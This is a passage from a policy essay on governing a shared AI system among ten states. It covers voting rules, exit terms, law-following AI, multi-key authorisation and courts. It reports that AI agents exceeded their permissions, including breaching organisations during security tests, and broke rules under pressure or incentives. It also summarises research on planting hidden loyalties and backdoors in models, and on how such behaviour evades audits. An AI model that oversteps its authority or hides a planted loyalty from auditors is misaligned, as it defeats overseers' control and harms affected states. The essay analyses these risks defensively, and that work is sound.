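| B | 15 | 38 | 5.4% | 120 | 14.5% |
| C | 10 | 36 | 5.1% | 78 | 9.4% |
| D to J, each | 5 | 22 | 3.1% | 36 | 4.4% |
| All ten | 100 | 702 | 100% | 826 | 100% |

When a decision needs more than 50 votes, A has two-fifths of the votes but two-thirds of the power. B has 15 votes and C has 10, but their power is almost the same because B's five extra votes rarely change the outcome.

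The index's main weakness is that it treats every combination of states as equally likely. If B always sided with A, the two would have 55 votes and could pass anything, leaving the other eight with no power. If D to J always voted together, A's share would fall from 67.5% to 42%, but their own combined share would rise only from 22% to 25%. B would gain most, rising from 5% to 25%. The index is therefore better for comparing voting rules than for predicting votes.

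### How a higher threshold becomes a veto

J might ask for a 65-vote threshold to protect itself from A. A would then need 25 votes from other states to pass anything, and its share of power would fall to 45.5%. But the other nine states together have only 60 votes, so they could no longer pass anything without A.

If A votes yes, its proposal passes with 482 of the 512 possible combinations of the other states' votes under the lower threshold (94%), and with 376 under the higher one (73%). If A votes no, a proposal can still pass with 8 combinations under the lower threshold, but with none under the higher one. The higher threshold therefore protects J from A's proposals but also lets A block any limit on itself, such as a ban on closing another member's accounts.

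The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has worked this way for decades. Major policy decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has 16.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service. The other members together have 83.51%, so they can't pass a major decision without the United States. The World Bank has a similar rule, and the United States is the only member of either institution that can block a major decision alone.

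In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed on a reform that would give emerging economies more votes. Part of it, an amendment to the IMF's founding articles, had to be accepted by three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes. By April 2015 most members had approved the reform package and only American support was missing (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Congress consented that December, after holding up the reform for about five years. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*.

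Something similar has been happening since December 2023, when the members agreed to increase the IMF's permanent resources without changing anyone's share of the votes. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported in April 2026 that Congress had still not approved the deal, although two successive treasury secretaries had supported it. The next review of members' shares cannot finish until Congress approves it, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). An agreement among members to revise A's votes later would therefore be worth little if A's parliament could refuse to ratify the revision.

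The American veto does not cover the IMF's daily work, such as approving loan programmes, which takes half the votes, so the United States needs allies to stop one. An AI alliance could also set different thresholds for different decisions, and protect its members by requiring many votes to cut off a service but few to restore it. The members could also make A's permissions expire every year unless 65 votes renew them. A could not use its veto to keep those permissions, because blocking the renewal would end them.

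### Rules that limit A without giving it a veto

The table compares several rules. The final column matters most to a state that fears A, because it lists the support needed to pass a limit that A opposes.

| Rule (invented council) | A's share of power | Support A needs | Support needed against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 votes | 67.5% | B, or any three small states | B, C and six small states |
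| 65 votes | 45.5% | B and C, or five small states | Impossible |
| More than half, with A's votes capped at 25 | 36.6% | B and one small state, or four small states | B, C and four small states |
| More than 50 votes and six of the ten states | 26.5% | Any five states | B, C and six small states |
| 65 votes, or any eight states | 41.2% | B and C, or five small states | Any eight of the other nine |
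| More than half, with A excluded | None | Not applicable | B, C and two small states, or all seven small states |

A cap on each member's votes makes it harder for A to pass its own proposals and easier for the others to pass limits on A. In this council, the cap must be below 40 to have any effect, because A has exactly 40 votes. But A will resist a low cap if it pays 40% of the costs.

Measured only by A's share of power, counting states as well as votes gives the best protection. A's share drops to 26.5%, and each of the others has about 8%. But the rule doesn't make A easier to restrain, because A's opponents still need B, C and six small states. It also lets any five states block a decision, even the five smallest, which hold a quarter of the votes. J should want this rule for decisions that expand the alliance's powers and a different one for decisions that limit them.

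Barring a state from voting on its own conduct does most to help J. B, C and two small states could then forbid A to carry out its threat to cut J off. It is hard to decide which questions are about A's conduct, because A could describe the cut-off as a technical decision about data centres or as enforcement of its own export law. The alliance therefore needs a quick way to classify questions, and A's 40 votes should not count in that decision either. The rule should also apply to every member. J would then lose its vote when the council considered whether J had misused the police drones, but it would give up only 5 votes, far fewer than A's 40.

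### Intelsat's voting rules

Intelsat, an international organisation that governments founded in 1964, built and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. Its leading member state began with most of the votes and later gave up its majority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes that an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) follow Intelsat's example. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

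The first treaty gave the United States 61.0% of the votes and Britain, the next largest holder, 8.4%, according to the annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966). Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's figure must be right, because the listed shares add up to 100 only with 61.0. States that joined later could hold at most 17% together, and existing members' shares shrank in proportion to make room. The American share therefore could not fall below about 50.6%, which guaranteed the United States a majority.

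With 61% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, the main budget headings and the charges for using the system, needed at least 12.5 more votes from other members. On certain urgent matters, such as launches and contracts for the first satellites, 8.5 more votes were enough if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so if those three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these urgent decisions but not block them.

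Under the treaty, a meeting could not start unless members with at least 8.5 of the non-American votes attended, so the allies could also have stopped all business by staying away together. In practice, most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought.

The allies accepted this lopsided start partly because the treaty promised new terms later. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and the other governors shared any excess equally. According to the text on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three, whatever their share of the votes. A member with 40% could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three other governors on its side to block a decision.

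The rule of "65 votes, or any eight states" in the table above adapts this idea to ten members. A keeps a large influence over ordinary business, but nearly all the others can overrule it if they vote together. Intelsat also had a sensible way to settle disputes over whether a question was substantive or procedural. The chairman decided, and two-thirds of the governors present could overturn the decision, with each governor having one vote. An AI alliance could use the same procedure to decide when a question concerns a member's own conduct.

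#### A version for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, applies the model to a project with nine founding members. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Countries that agree to follow the project's rules would get 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy an AI model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

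The two-thirds requirement may limit the United States less than it appears to. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, at most 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States' 52% would be slightly more than two-thirds of those. The only real limit on American proposals would then be the need for six founders to agree. No combination of members could ever pass a limit that the United States opposed. To make up for this, the proposal would give the leaders of all founding members access to switches that shut down the data centres, and would divide the encrypted model weights among the founders.

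Forethought defends these terms by arguing that the United States would probably dominate AI even without the project, so a limited check is better than none. That is reasonable as long as the check works. Forethought also points out that the United States relies on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. The allies can therefore ask for more than they got in 1964, but they should ask early, because their bargaining power would shrink if the United States built up its own chip industry.

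Timing is the weakest part of the analogy. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could afford to wait for better terms. An AI leader might instead pull further ahead. The draft treaty in the 2026 proposal would set permanent terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. By then the host might no longer need anything from the others. Intelsat's permanent agreement also took effect three years after its target of January 1970, and the first treaty, with its American majority, applied until then. The ten states could avoid this by agreeing at the start that A's votes will fall to 25 on a fixed date unless the members have adopted a different arrangement.

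### Why a leading state might refuse

A state that expects to lose votes has little reason to join a body in which it has no veto. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. No state, not even a permanent member of the Security Council, could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working.

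The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and keep the veto. Baruch described ending the veto as a way to stop cheats, but Moscow could expect to be in the minority in any such body and saw it as a way for an American-led majority to overrule it. On 30 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The veto was only one obstacle, since Moscow also disliked the proposed inspections and was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

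A is in a harder position than either country was in 1946, because it has the technology that others want to control, as the United States did, and may expect the others to vote against it, as the Soviet Union did. A is more likely to agree if it loses its vote only on a short list of acts, such as cutting off a member or directing police in another state. It could keep its full weight on budgets and technical choices, where it would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. The others would also have to offer something A could not easily get alone, as Intelsat's members did when they provided the ground stations without which the satellites were useless.

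If A refuses even the short list, the members will find that out before they depend on its system. They could then join only for services they can replace.

### States that are affected but have no vote

Suppose an eleventh state, K, has a power line to J but does not belong to the alliance. When the alliance's dispatch system sends electricity through J, it can overload K's lines or leave K short on a cold evening. K's power in the council is zero under every rule in the table. The same is true of a distant country that merely competes with the alliance's members for chips.

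Forethought's 2026 proposal would give non-members benefits but no influence. Countries that stop training frontier models would count as "in good standing" and receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, part of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These countries would be allotted 10% of the shares, half divided equally among them and half by population. Countries that did not comply would lose all AI-related trade, whereas Belfield would deny them only advanced chips.

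Such benefits are worth having, but K would keep them only while the members judged it to be in good standing. Because this counts as a major decision, the United States could block K's return to the list. K should therefore ask for published criteria and for its benefits to continue until the members have proved a violation.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes including outsiders in a different way, by encouraging people around the world to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. It argues that this would be more inclusive and practical than a project modelled on Intelsat, especially if AGI comes soon. But only people who can afford shares would get them, and the shares may carry little control, as Anthropic's do. Dividends also wouldn't relieve K's overloaded power lines.

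Full membership would give K a vote but might cost more than K can pay. Intelsat partly solved this problem for its small members. Under its permanent agreement, five or more members from the same region could share a governor however little they had invested, though there could be no more than five such governors. These governors had some influence because one way of reaching a decision depended on how many governors were in favor, regardless of how many votes each held.

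The alliance could give neighbouring non-members a similar shared seat, with the right to see proposals in advance and speak but not vote. It could also let these neighbours delay a decision for 60 days if they can show that it would harm them directly, after which the council would vote again. Members will object that a rival could use the delay to obstruct them, so it should apply only once to each proposal and not in emergencies. The alliance should need K's consent for anything it does on K's territory, such as running cameras or sending drones, because a right to speak is too weak in those cases.

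### Terms for leaving

A right to leave gives J some influence even if J loses every vote, because A may make concessions to keep J in the alliance. But J's threat to leave isn't credible if A knows that J has no fallback, because leaving would then hurt J far more than it would hurt A.

Intelsat's first treaty allowed any government to leave on three months' notice. For an electricity system that may be too short. State D in the earlier example needed 120 days for a replacement, so after 90 days' notice it would still lose $70m a day for 30 days, or about $2.1bn. The notice period should be at least as long as the replacement takes, which a cut-off drill can show. A's notice period should be much longer than the others', perhaps two years, because A's departure would end the service for everyone.

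A departing state should keep its vote on the existing service until the day it leaves, though it has no good claim to vote on projects that will start after that. After Intelsat sold its satellites to a private company, its governments kept a small supervisory body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO). Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, a state loses its vote as soon as it gives notice, although it remains a party for three more months. If the ten-state alliance copied this rule, A could raise J's prices or reduce its service while J was still connected but could no longer vote against the change.

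The same protection should apply to expulsion. ITSO's members can decide to treat a state that has broken its obligations as having withdrawn, with immediate effect. That does little harm because ITSO no longer runs satellites, but in the alliance the same rule would let members legally cut off a country's electricity dispatch overnight.

The treaty should also settle what a leaver takes with it:

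- *Data.* J needs its grid records, maps and fault reports in a format that other software can read. It should receive them regularly from the first year, since A might delay a single large transfer at the end. J can ask A to delete its copies, but A will probably keep some benefit, because whatever a model has learned from J's data is hard to remove.
- *Weights.* A will fear that J could pass them to a rival. One compromise is a licence to keep using the last version for essential services, on computers in another member state. J would still need chips and engineers, and the model would gradually become outdated.
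- *Staff.* J's engineers should spend time running the system and not just watching A's people do it. Their contracts must not stop them from working for J's grid afterwards. Even so, A's export law might treat some of what they know as controlled technology.
- *Money.* J may have paid for data centres that it can no longer use. Intelsat's first treaty let a departing member transfer its rights and obligations to another state with the committee's approval, which gave it a chance to recover part of its investment.

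A member that leaves an alliance may lose the right to use its technology. Intelsat's treaty let members use inventions from the organisation's contracts without paying royalties, but only for equipment in the shared satellite system, not for a rival one. J should check whether its licence for the alliance's software contains a similar restriction.

Debts can also make leaving harder. A government that left Intelsat had to pay what it already owed, plus a sum for the future costs of contracts signed before it gave notice. If the government and the committee could not agree on that sum within three months, the committee decided it alone, despite being a party to the dispute. In the invented council, A would have 40 of the votes on the sum. A formula in the treaty, applied by an outside arbitrator, would be fairer.

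J's departure would also affect the states that remain. Without J's 5 votes the council would have 95, and A could pass a proposal with any two small states instead of three. A's share of power would rise from 67.5% to 73%. The other small states therefore have their own reason to support J before it leaves, or to negotiate a right to leave together on the same terms. If several left at once, they could share a replacement system, and A would lose enough customers to take a threat to leave seriously.

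## Building limits into the AI systems

In the invented alliance, good terms for voting and leaving would not stop engineers in A from closing J's accounts, so the members may want limits built into the AI systems. They could design the AI to refuse unlawful orders, publish the rules it has to follow, test it for hidden loyalties, and require several states to approve its most dangerous actions. Each of these limits can fail, and an alliance that relies on only one should know how that limit can fail.

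### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, to refuse illegal orders. These agents would be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. The laws they must follow would include core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so programmers no longer need to translate each law into code, as earlier scholars tended to assume they would.

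AI agents do not reliably follow the law by default. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents with neutral instructions obeyed websites' bans on automated copying less than 5% of the time. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives and pressure from managers each led to large failures, and writing the rule into the system's instructions did not prevent them. Naming a penalty could make matters worse, because the agent then weighed the penalty against the gain. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents and humans violated copyright about equally often under neutral conditions, but that agents did substantially worse than humans when both were told to respect it.

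These experiments covered commercial rules, and a model might refuse an order to attack protesters much more firmly than an order to copy a website. They also tested ordinary models, not ones designed to the standard that O'Keefe and colleagues want. But the experiments are a good reason for J to ask for test results before believing that a police system follows the law.

#### Whose law applies

An order to cut J off may be legal in A. If A's government issued it under A's export law, an AI that followed A's law would carry it out. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it, as J would have in this case.

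The alliance could instead require the system to obey the laws of all ten states, but these will sometimes conflict. A's law might require the system to hand over camera footage that J's law forbids it to share. A more workable rule is that each action must be legal in the state where it takes effect and comply with the alliance's treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty. If the treaty bans cutting off a member without a council vote, the system should refuse A's order to do so, even though A's law allows it.

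Somebody still has to interpret the treaty. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own reading of the law, but the agent might reach very unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, although many rules that bind governments never come before a court. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every agent at once, and suggest panels of judges chosen at random. In the alliance, one judge in A could change how police systems behave in ten countries, so the panel should include judges from several members.

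Law-following AI gives little protection against bad laws. If J's parliament banned opposition rallies, the system would help break them up unless the treaty protected the right to assemble. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for law to develop. They expect the main objection to be that their requirements would slow governments' adoption of AI, and they have not yet worked out how to avoid that delay.

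### Published rules of behaviour

Citizens of J cannot tell whether the system has broken a rule they have never seen. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the law could make developers disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. The alliance could go further and publish all the rules for its three services. One rule might be that the public-safety system never moves police away from a member country's parliament on instructions from outside that country. J's police could then compare the record of each night's orders with the published rules.

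J can also test a rule before relying on it. If its officials send 300 varied test orders that the system should refuse, and it refuses them all, they can be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than 1% of such orders. But even at a 1% failure rate, somebody who kept rewording an order would have a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. The system should report refused orders to all ten members so that they notice the first few attempts.

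Published rules are useful only if the running system is the one that the members tested. The members could record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, instructions and filters, and this fingerprint would change if anyone altered any of them. J's equipment could then reject commands from any version that the members had not approved. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggest that governments' AI agents could refuse to deal with other agents that cannot prove they follow the law.

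Changes to the rules should need approval by more than half the votes and at least six of the ten states, because a change can expand the alliance's powers. Urgent security repairs cannot wait for that approval, so A could install one at once if it told the members immediately and the repair lapsed after 14 days unless they approved it. But A might describe an unwelcome change as a repair, and members who receive weekly updates may stop reading them. A rule can also be too vague to test, such as "The system acts proportionately", which would permit almost anything.

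### Tests for hidden loyalties

An AI with a hidden loyalty could follow the published rules for years before helping its beneficiary stage a coup, so auditors need a way to find the loyalty first. Researchers test detection methods by planting a loyalty in a model and then trying to find it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

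Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways, without examining their internal workings, and collected 30 answers for each method and model. Questions that did not name the politician revealed nothing, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew who the politician was, the most successful method exposed the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers, or 17%. Even a low rate is useful, because one revealing answer is enough to raise suspicion. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being revealing, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 will be. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples with more ordinary training data, no method exposed the loyalty in more than 1 answer in 30.

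J's auditors would first suspect A's president and its main AI company, but they might not think of a foreign intelligence service that had tampered with A's training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Testing every possibility would take many conversations. With 20 suspects, 500 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, J would need 200,000. It would also need an untampered model for comparison, because a model can seem loyal without having been tampered with. When Lamerton and Roger's auditing software was given both the politician's identity and the trigger, even the smallest model without the planted loyalty gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of its conversations.

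Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random examples from each data set and rated how worrying they were. Where one example in eight was planted, 5 of the 7 with the worst rating were planted. Where one in 32 was planted, 1 of the 3 with the worst rating was. These numbers are very small, but even one planted example would justify an investigation. J could run this check only if A handed over the real training data. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the examples.

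*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of behaviour. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted in it, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was correct. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, in which another AI wrote many varied openings for the model to complete. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools. Tools that read a model's internal workings did worse than the best questioning tools, and on models with the stronger training against confessing, they did worse on average than ordinary conversation.

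A clean audit result should therefore reassure J only a little. Suppose J thinks there is a 10% chance that the alliance's model has a hidden loyalty, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of hidden loyalties, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the chance falls only to 8%.

Nobody knows how well either detection rate would carry over to a real loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the readability of a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained the test model. More skilled investigators might also detect more. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

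In the most sophisticated loyalties, a model schemes for its beneficiary without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne believe that current models lack the abilities this requires, but that models may soon acquire them. They consider all the main defences seriously underdeveloped. One of these, AI control, is designed to block harmful actions as they happen, because auditors may never be certain about a model. Members can apply the same idea to the most dangerous actions by requiring approval from several governments.

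### Joint authorisation

Suppose each of the ten states holds one digital key, and certain actions need seven. Suppose plotters have a 20% chance of capturing each key, for instance by bribing or blackmailing the official who holds it, and that the captures are independent. The chance that they capture one particular set of seven keys and miss the other three is 0.2⁷ × 0.8³, or about 0.00066%. There are 120 possible sets of seven, so the chance of capturing exactly seven keys is about 0.079%. Adding the chances of capturing eight, nine or ten brings the chance of capturing at least seven to about 0.09%.

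The plotters need fewer keys to block an action than to take one. With four keys, they can block any legitimate action, because the remaining six are too few to approve it. The chance that they have at least four is 12%.

| Keys needed (invented figures) | Plotters can authorise an abuse | Plotters can block a legitimate action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 10 | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.09% | 12% |
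| 9 of 10 | 0.0004% | 62% |

Most of this protection depends on the keyholders being independent of one another. Suppose A can pressure three other states, perhaps by threatening their electricity supply. Plotters who capture A's government then start with four keys and need only three of the remaining six. The chance of an authorised abuse rises from 0.09% to 2%, and the chance of a blocked action from 12% to 27%. If A can pressure seven others, it does not need its own key, and the chance of abuse is about 20%, the same as if A decided alone. A state without a fallback is therefore a poor keyholder, whatever the treaty provides.

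The keys can also fail together for technical reasons. One company might make all ten key devices, or the ten officials might ask the same AI whether a request is justified. If that AI is loyal to A, its advice alone could produce all seven approvals.

A copy of the weights outside the key system removes the protection, since A can run it without asking anyone. The chance of abuse is again at least 20%. The members can limit the damage by putting the lock on the equipment that carries out the action, not on the model. If J's drones check for seven valid keys before they use force, they will not carry out a command written by A's private copy. A could still use the copy to analyse J's stolen data or to direct its own drones.

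O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that special chips might one day block uncertified agents from running. Such chips could make private copies harder to run if A did not control the certificates.

Keys can prevent an action, but they cannot force anyone to act. Even if closing J's accounts needed seven keys, A could switch off the data centre for everybody, so J still needs its fallback.

#### Which actions should need many keys

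An action should need approval from many parties if wrongful use would do serious or permanent harm and delay would do less harm. Only a few should be needed to stop a system, because they may have to act before they can persuade anyone else.

| Action in the invented alliance | Keys needed |
|---|---|
| Use force against people in a member state | That state's key and six others |
| Close a member's accounts | Seven |
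| Change the model or its published rules | Seven, in addition to the council vote |
| Copy the weights to a new place | Seven |
| Pause the AI in one state | That state's key alone |
| Pause the AI everywhere | Three, then five to continue after 24 hours |

The first rule protects people from their own government as well as from A. If J's president wanted to use the drones against a peaceful crowd, he would need six of the other nine keys, and the chance that his allies had captured that many is about 0.3%. But collecting seven approvals could take too long during a terrorist attack, so J would have to rely on human officers, who need no keys.

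A pause that is easy to start is also easy to misuse. Plotters have a 32% chance of holding the three keys needed for a general pause. That risk would be intolerable if a pause left ten countries without electricity, so a pause should return control to each state's own engineers, and the members should test that handover in their cut-off drills. Plotters would have only a 3.3% chance of holding the five keys needed to extend an unnecessary pause beyond a day, and a 0.6% chance of holding the six needed to block the extension of a necessary one. Everyday work, such as sending a police crew to a burglary, should need no keys, or officials will start approving requests without reading them.

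### Agents that exceed their authority

All four limits assume that the AI stays within the permissions people have given it. Incident reports from 2026 show that agents sometimes exceed these permissions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". In September, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

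The first two cases happened during security tests that gave agents hacking tasks, so they do not show how often an electricity or police system would exceed its authority. They do show that a written limit does not physically stop an agent. An agent that goes beyond its task may never ask for the seven keys, or may find equipment that does not check for them.

The devices that check the keys should therefore be simple machines that run no AI and that the alliance's agents cannot update. An agent may have written a request, so keyholders should confirm the reason for it with a person in the state concerned. Being able to disconnect the system by hand also helps protect a state from the AI as well as from A.

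## Arranging courts, inspectors and limits on emergency powers

Keys and tests may prevent an abuse, but they don't help a person the system has already harmed. Suppose the invented alliance's public-safety system mistakes a shopkeeper in J for a wanted man. J's police arrest him, his bank freezes his account and his shop closes. He wants someone to clear his name in all ten states and pay for the damage. J's police reply that they acted on the alliance's alert. The alliance claims immunity, and the company that runs the computers points to its contract with the alliance. J's courts usually cannot judge A's government for its official acts, because A is a foreign state.

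### Immunity and the cholera claims in Haiti

States often give the international organisations they create immunity, which means courts cannot hear a case against the organisation unless it agrees. They have good reason to do this, because without immunity, judges in one state could take control of a body that belongs to ten. A looser alliance may be even harder to sue. Pax Silica has no central body, so anyone it harmed would have to sue a member government or a company.

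Immunity can also leave victims without any remedy. Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, days after UN peacekeepers arrived from Nepal, where the disease was spreading. A contractor emptied the tanks at their camp, and the waste reached the Artibonite River. *Extreme poverty and human rights*, which Alston (2016) wrote as a UN special rapporteur, gives the official toll by May 2016 as 9,145 deaths and almost 780,000 infections. Alston considers the evidence against the peacekeeping mission overwhelming.

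The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a standing commission to hear claims. In November 2011, 5,000 victims asked for one, along with compensation, an apology and investment in clean water. The UN refused in February 2013. The Institute for Justice & Democracy in Haiti, which supported the claims, says the UN called them "not receivable" because they would involve reviewing political and policy matters (IJDH, 2020). The UN was therefore able to decide whether claims against itself would be heard.

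The victims then sued in New York. The treaty that gives the UN immunity also requires it to provide a way to settle private disputes, and the victims argued that the UN could not have immunity without doing so. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. The treaty names only one exception to immunity, an express waiver. The judges declined to infer another condition because the treaty had no phrase such as "provided that" or "on condition that" to create one.

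The UN accepted moral but not legal responsibility that August, and the secretary-general apologised in December. AP's *Expert calls UN response to cholera in Haiti ‘a disgrace’* reported that a new trust fund was meant to raise at least $400m, but contributions were voluntary. IJDH's *Violations of the Right to Effective Remedy* later reported that a total of about $5.6m had been allocated to community projects, or roughly $7 for each person infected, excluding other spending on fighting the disease.

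The ten states can avoid this result by adding one sentence to their treaty saying that the alliance is immune only while an independent tribunal is hearing claims and the alliance is paying the tribunal's awards. The tribunal, not the alliance, should decide whether a claim is about policy. Automation makes this more important, because the setting that led to the shopkeeper's arrest is also a policy that applies to millions of people. A may fear endless lawsuits, but Alston points out that the UN had already accepted liability to third parties in other cases.

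### Jam and the place where the harm happens

The US Supreme Court narrowed the immunity of many international organisations in 2019. Farmers and fishermen in the Indian state of Gujarat had sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), a development lender in Washington, over pollution from a coal-fired power plant it had helped finance. A 1945 US law gives such organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. The court ruled seven to one that this means the immunity governments have today, which does not cover some commercial activities, rather than the almost absolute immunity they had in 1945. Perkins and Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, called the decision a sea change. They are lawyers at a firm that had defended a development bank's absolute immunity in an earlier case.

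The villagers still lost. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit accepted for the sake of argument that the plant would not have existed without the IFC's money. But it found that the core of the complaint was the plant's construction and operation in India, even though the IFC had made its lending decisions in Washington. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

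The shopkeeper would have a similar problem in A's courts if they reasoned the same way. A computer in A produced the alert, but the arrest and the losses happened in J. The alliance itself sent the alert, whereas a separate company ran the Indian plant, but that difference might not be enough. The D.C. Circuit relied on an earlier case about a woman who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by one of the state railway's trains in Austria. The Supreme Court placed the core of that case abroad too. Policing is also a governmental activity, so the commercial exception would probably not apply, although it might cover an electricity service that the alliance sells.

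The treaty should therefore name the courts that can hear each kind of claim and waive immunity in them. The simplest rule is to let people sue where the harm happened.

### Kadi and the right to know the reasons

J's own courts may be able to help the shopkeeper without ruling on the alliance. In October 2001 a UN committee listed Yassin Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so through its own regulation. *Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds* (2008), a summary of the judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Communities, explains that the court could review the EU's regulation but not the UN's resolution. The court annulled the freeze because nobody had told Kadi the evidence against him. The authorities did not have to warn him beforehand,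 since he could have moved the money, but they had to give him their reasons as soon as possible afterwards.

Kadi won a right to be heard, but the court kept his money frozen for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. It added that the freeze might turn out to be justified.

A court in J could likewise order J's police to stop acting on the alert, but it could not delete the alert from A's computers or prevent an arrest in the other nine states. Only someone with authority over the shared list could do that.

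The UN has had such a channel for its list since at least 2011, when its ombudsperson concluded a case. People often credit the Kadi ruling with this reform, though the order of events alone does not prove it. The ombudsperson investigates, interviews the person and reports to the committee, which decides. By September 2024 the committee had granted 71 of 102 requests, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). This 70% success rate suggests the review matters, but the share of wrong listings across the whole list may be lower, because people with strong cases may be likelier to apply. The ombudsperson also depends on governments for evidence, and in two cases completed that year seven states did not reply. He thinks many listed people do not know about the procedure.

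Reasons are harder to give when software makes the decision. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that legal standards for giving reasons and for judicial review still assume that human officials make the decisions. If the shopkeeper is told only that his face matched with a score of 0.93, he has nothing to dispute. He needs the two photographs, the score that triggers an alert, the system's error rate for people like him and the name of the officer who approved the arrest. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards is no substitute, because it may not describe what produced the alert.

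The UN's procedure is also far too small to copy. Suppose the ten states have 100 million residents and the system wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, each year. If a review takes two working days, the tribunal needs about 90 reviewers, whereas the UN ombudsperson has completed fewer than ten cases a year. As a first remedy, every alert should therefore lapse automatically after seven days unless a named officer confirms it in writing. The tribunal can then concentrate on the remaining cases. It should be able to correct a record in all ten states, suspend a setting that causes many errors and award compensation. At $5,000 a person, 10,000 awards would cost $50m a year. The alliance should cover this from its ordinary fees rather than appeal for donations after a disaster.

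### What inspectors need

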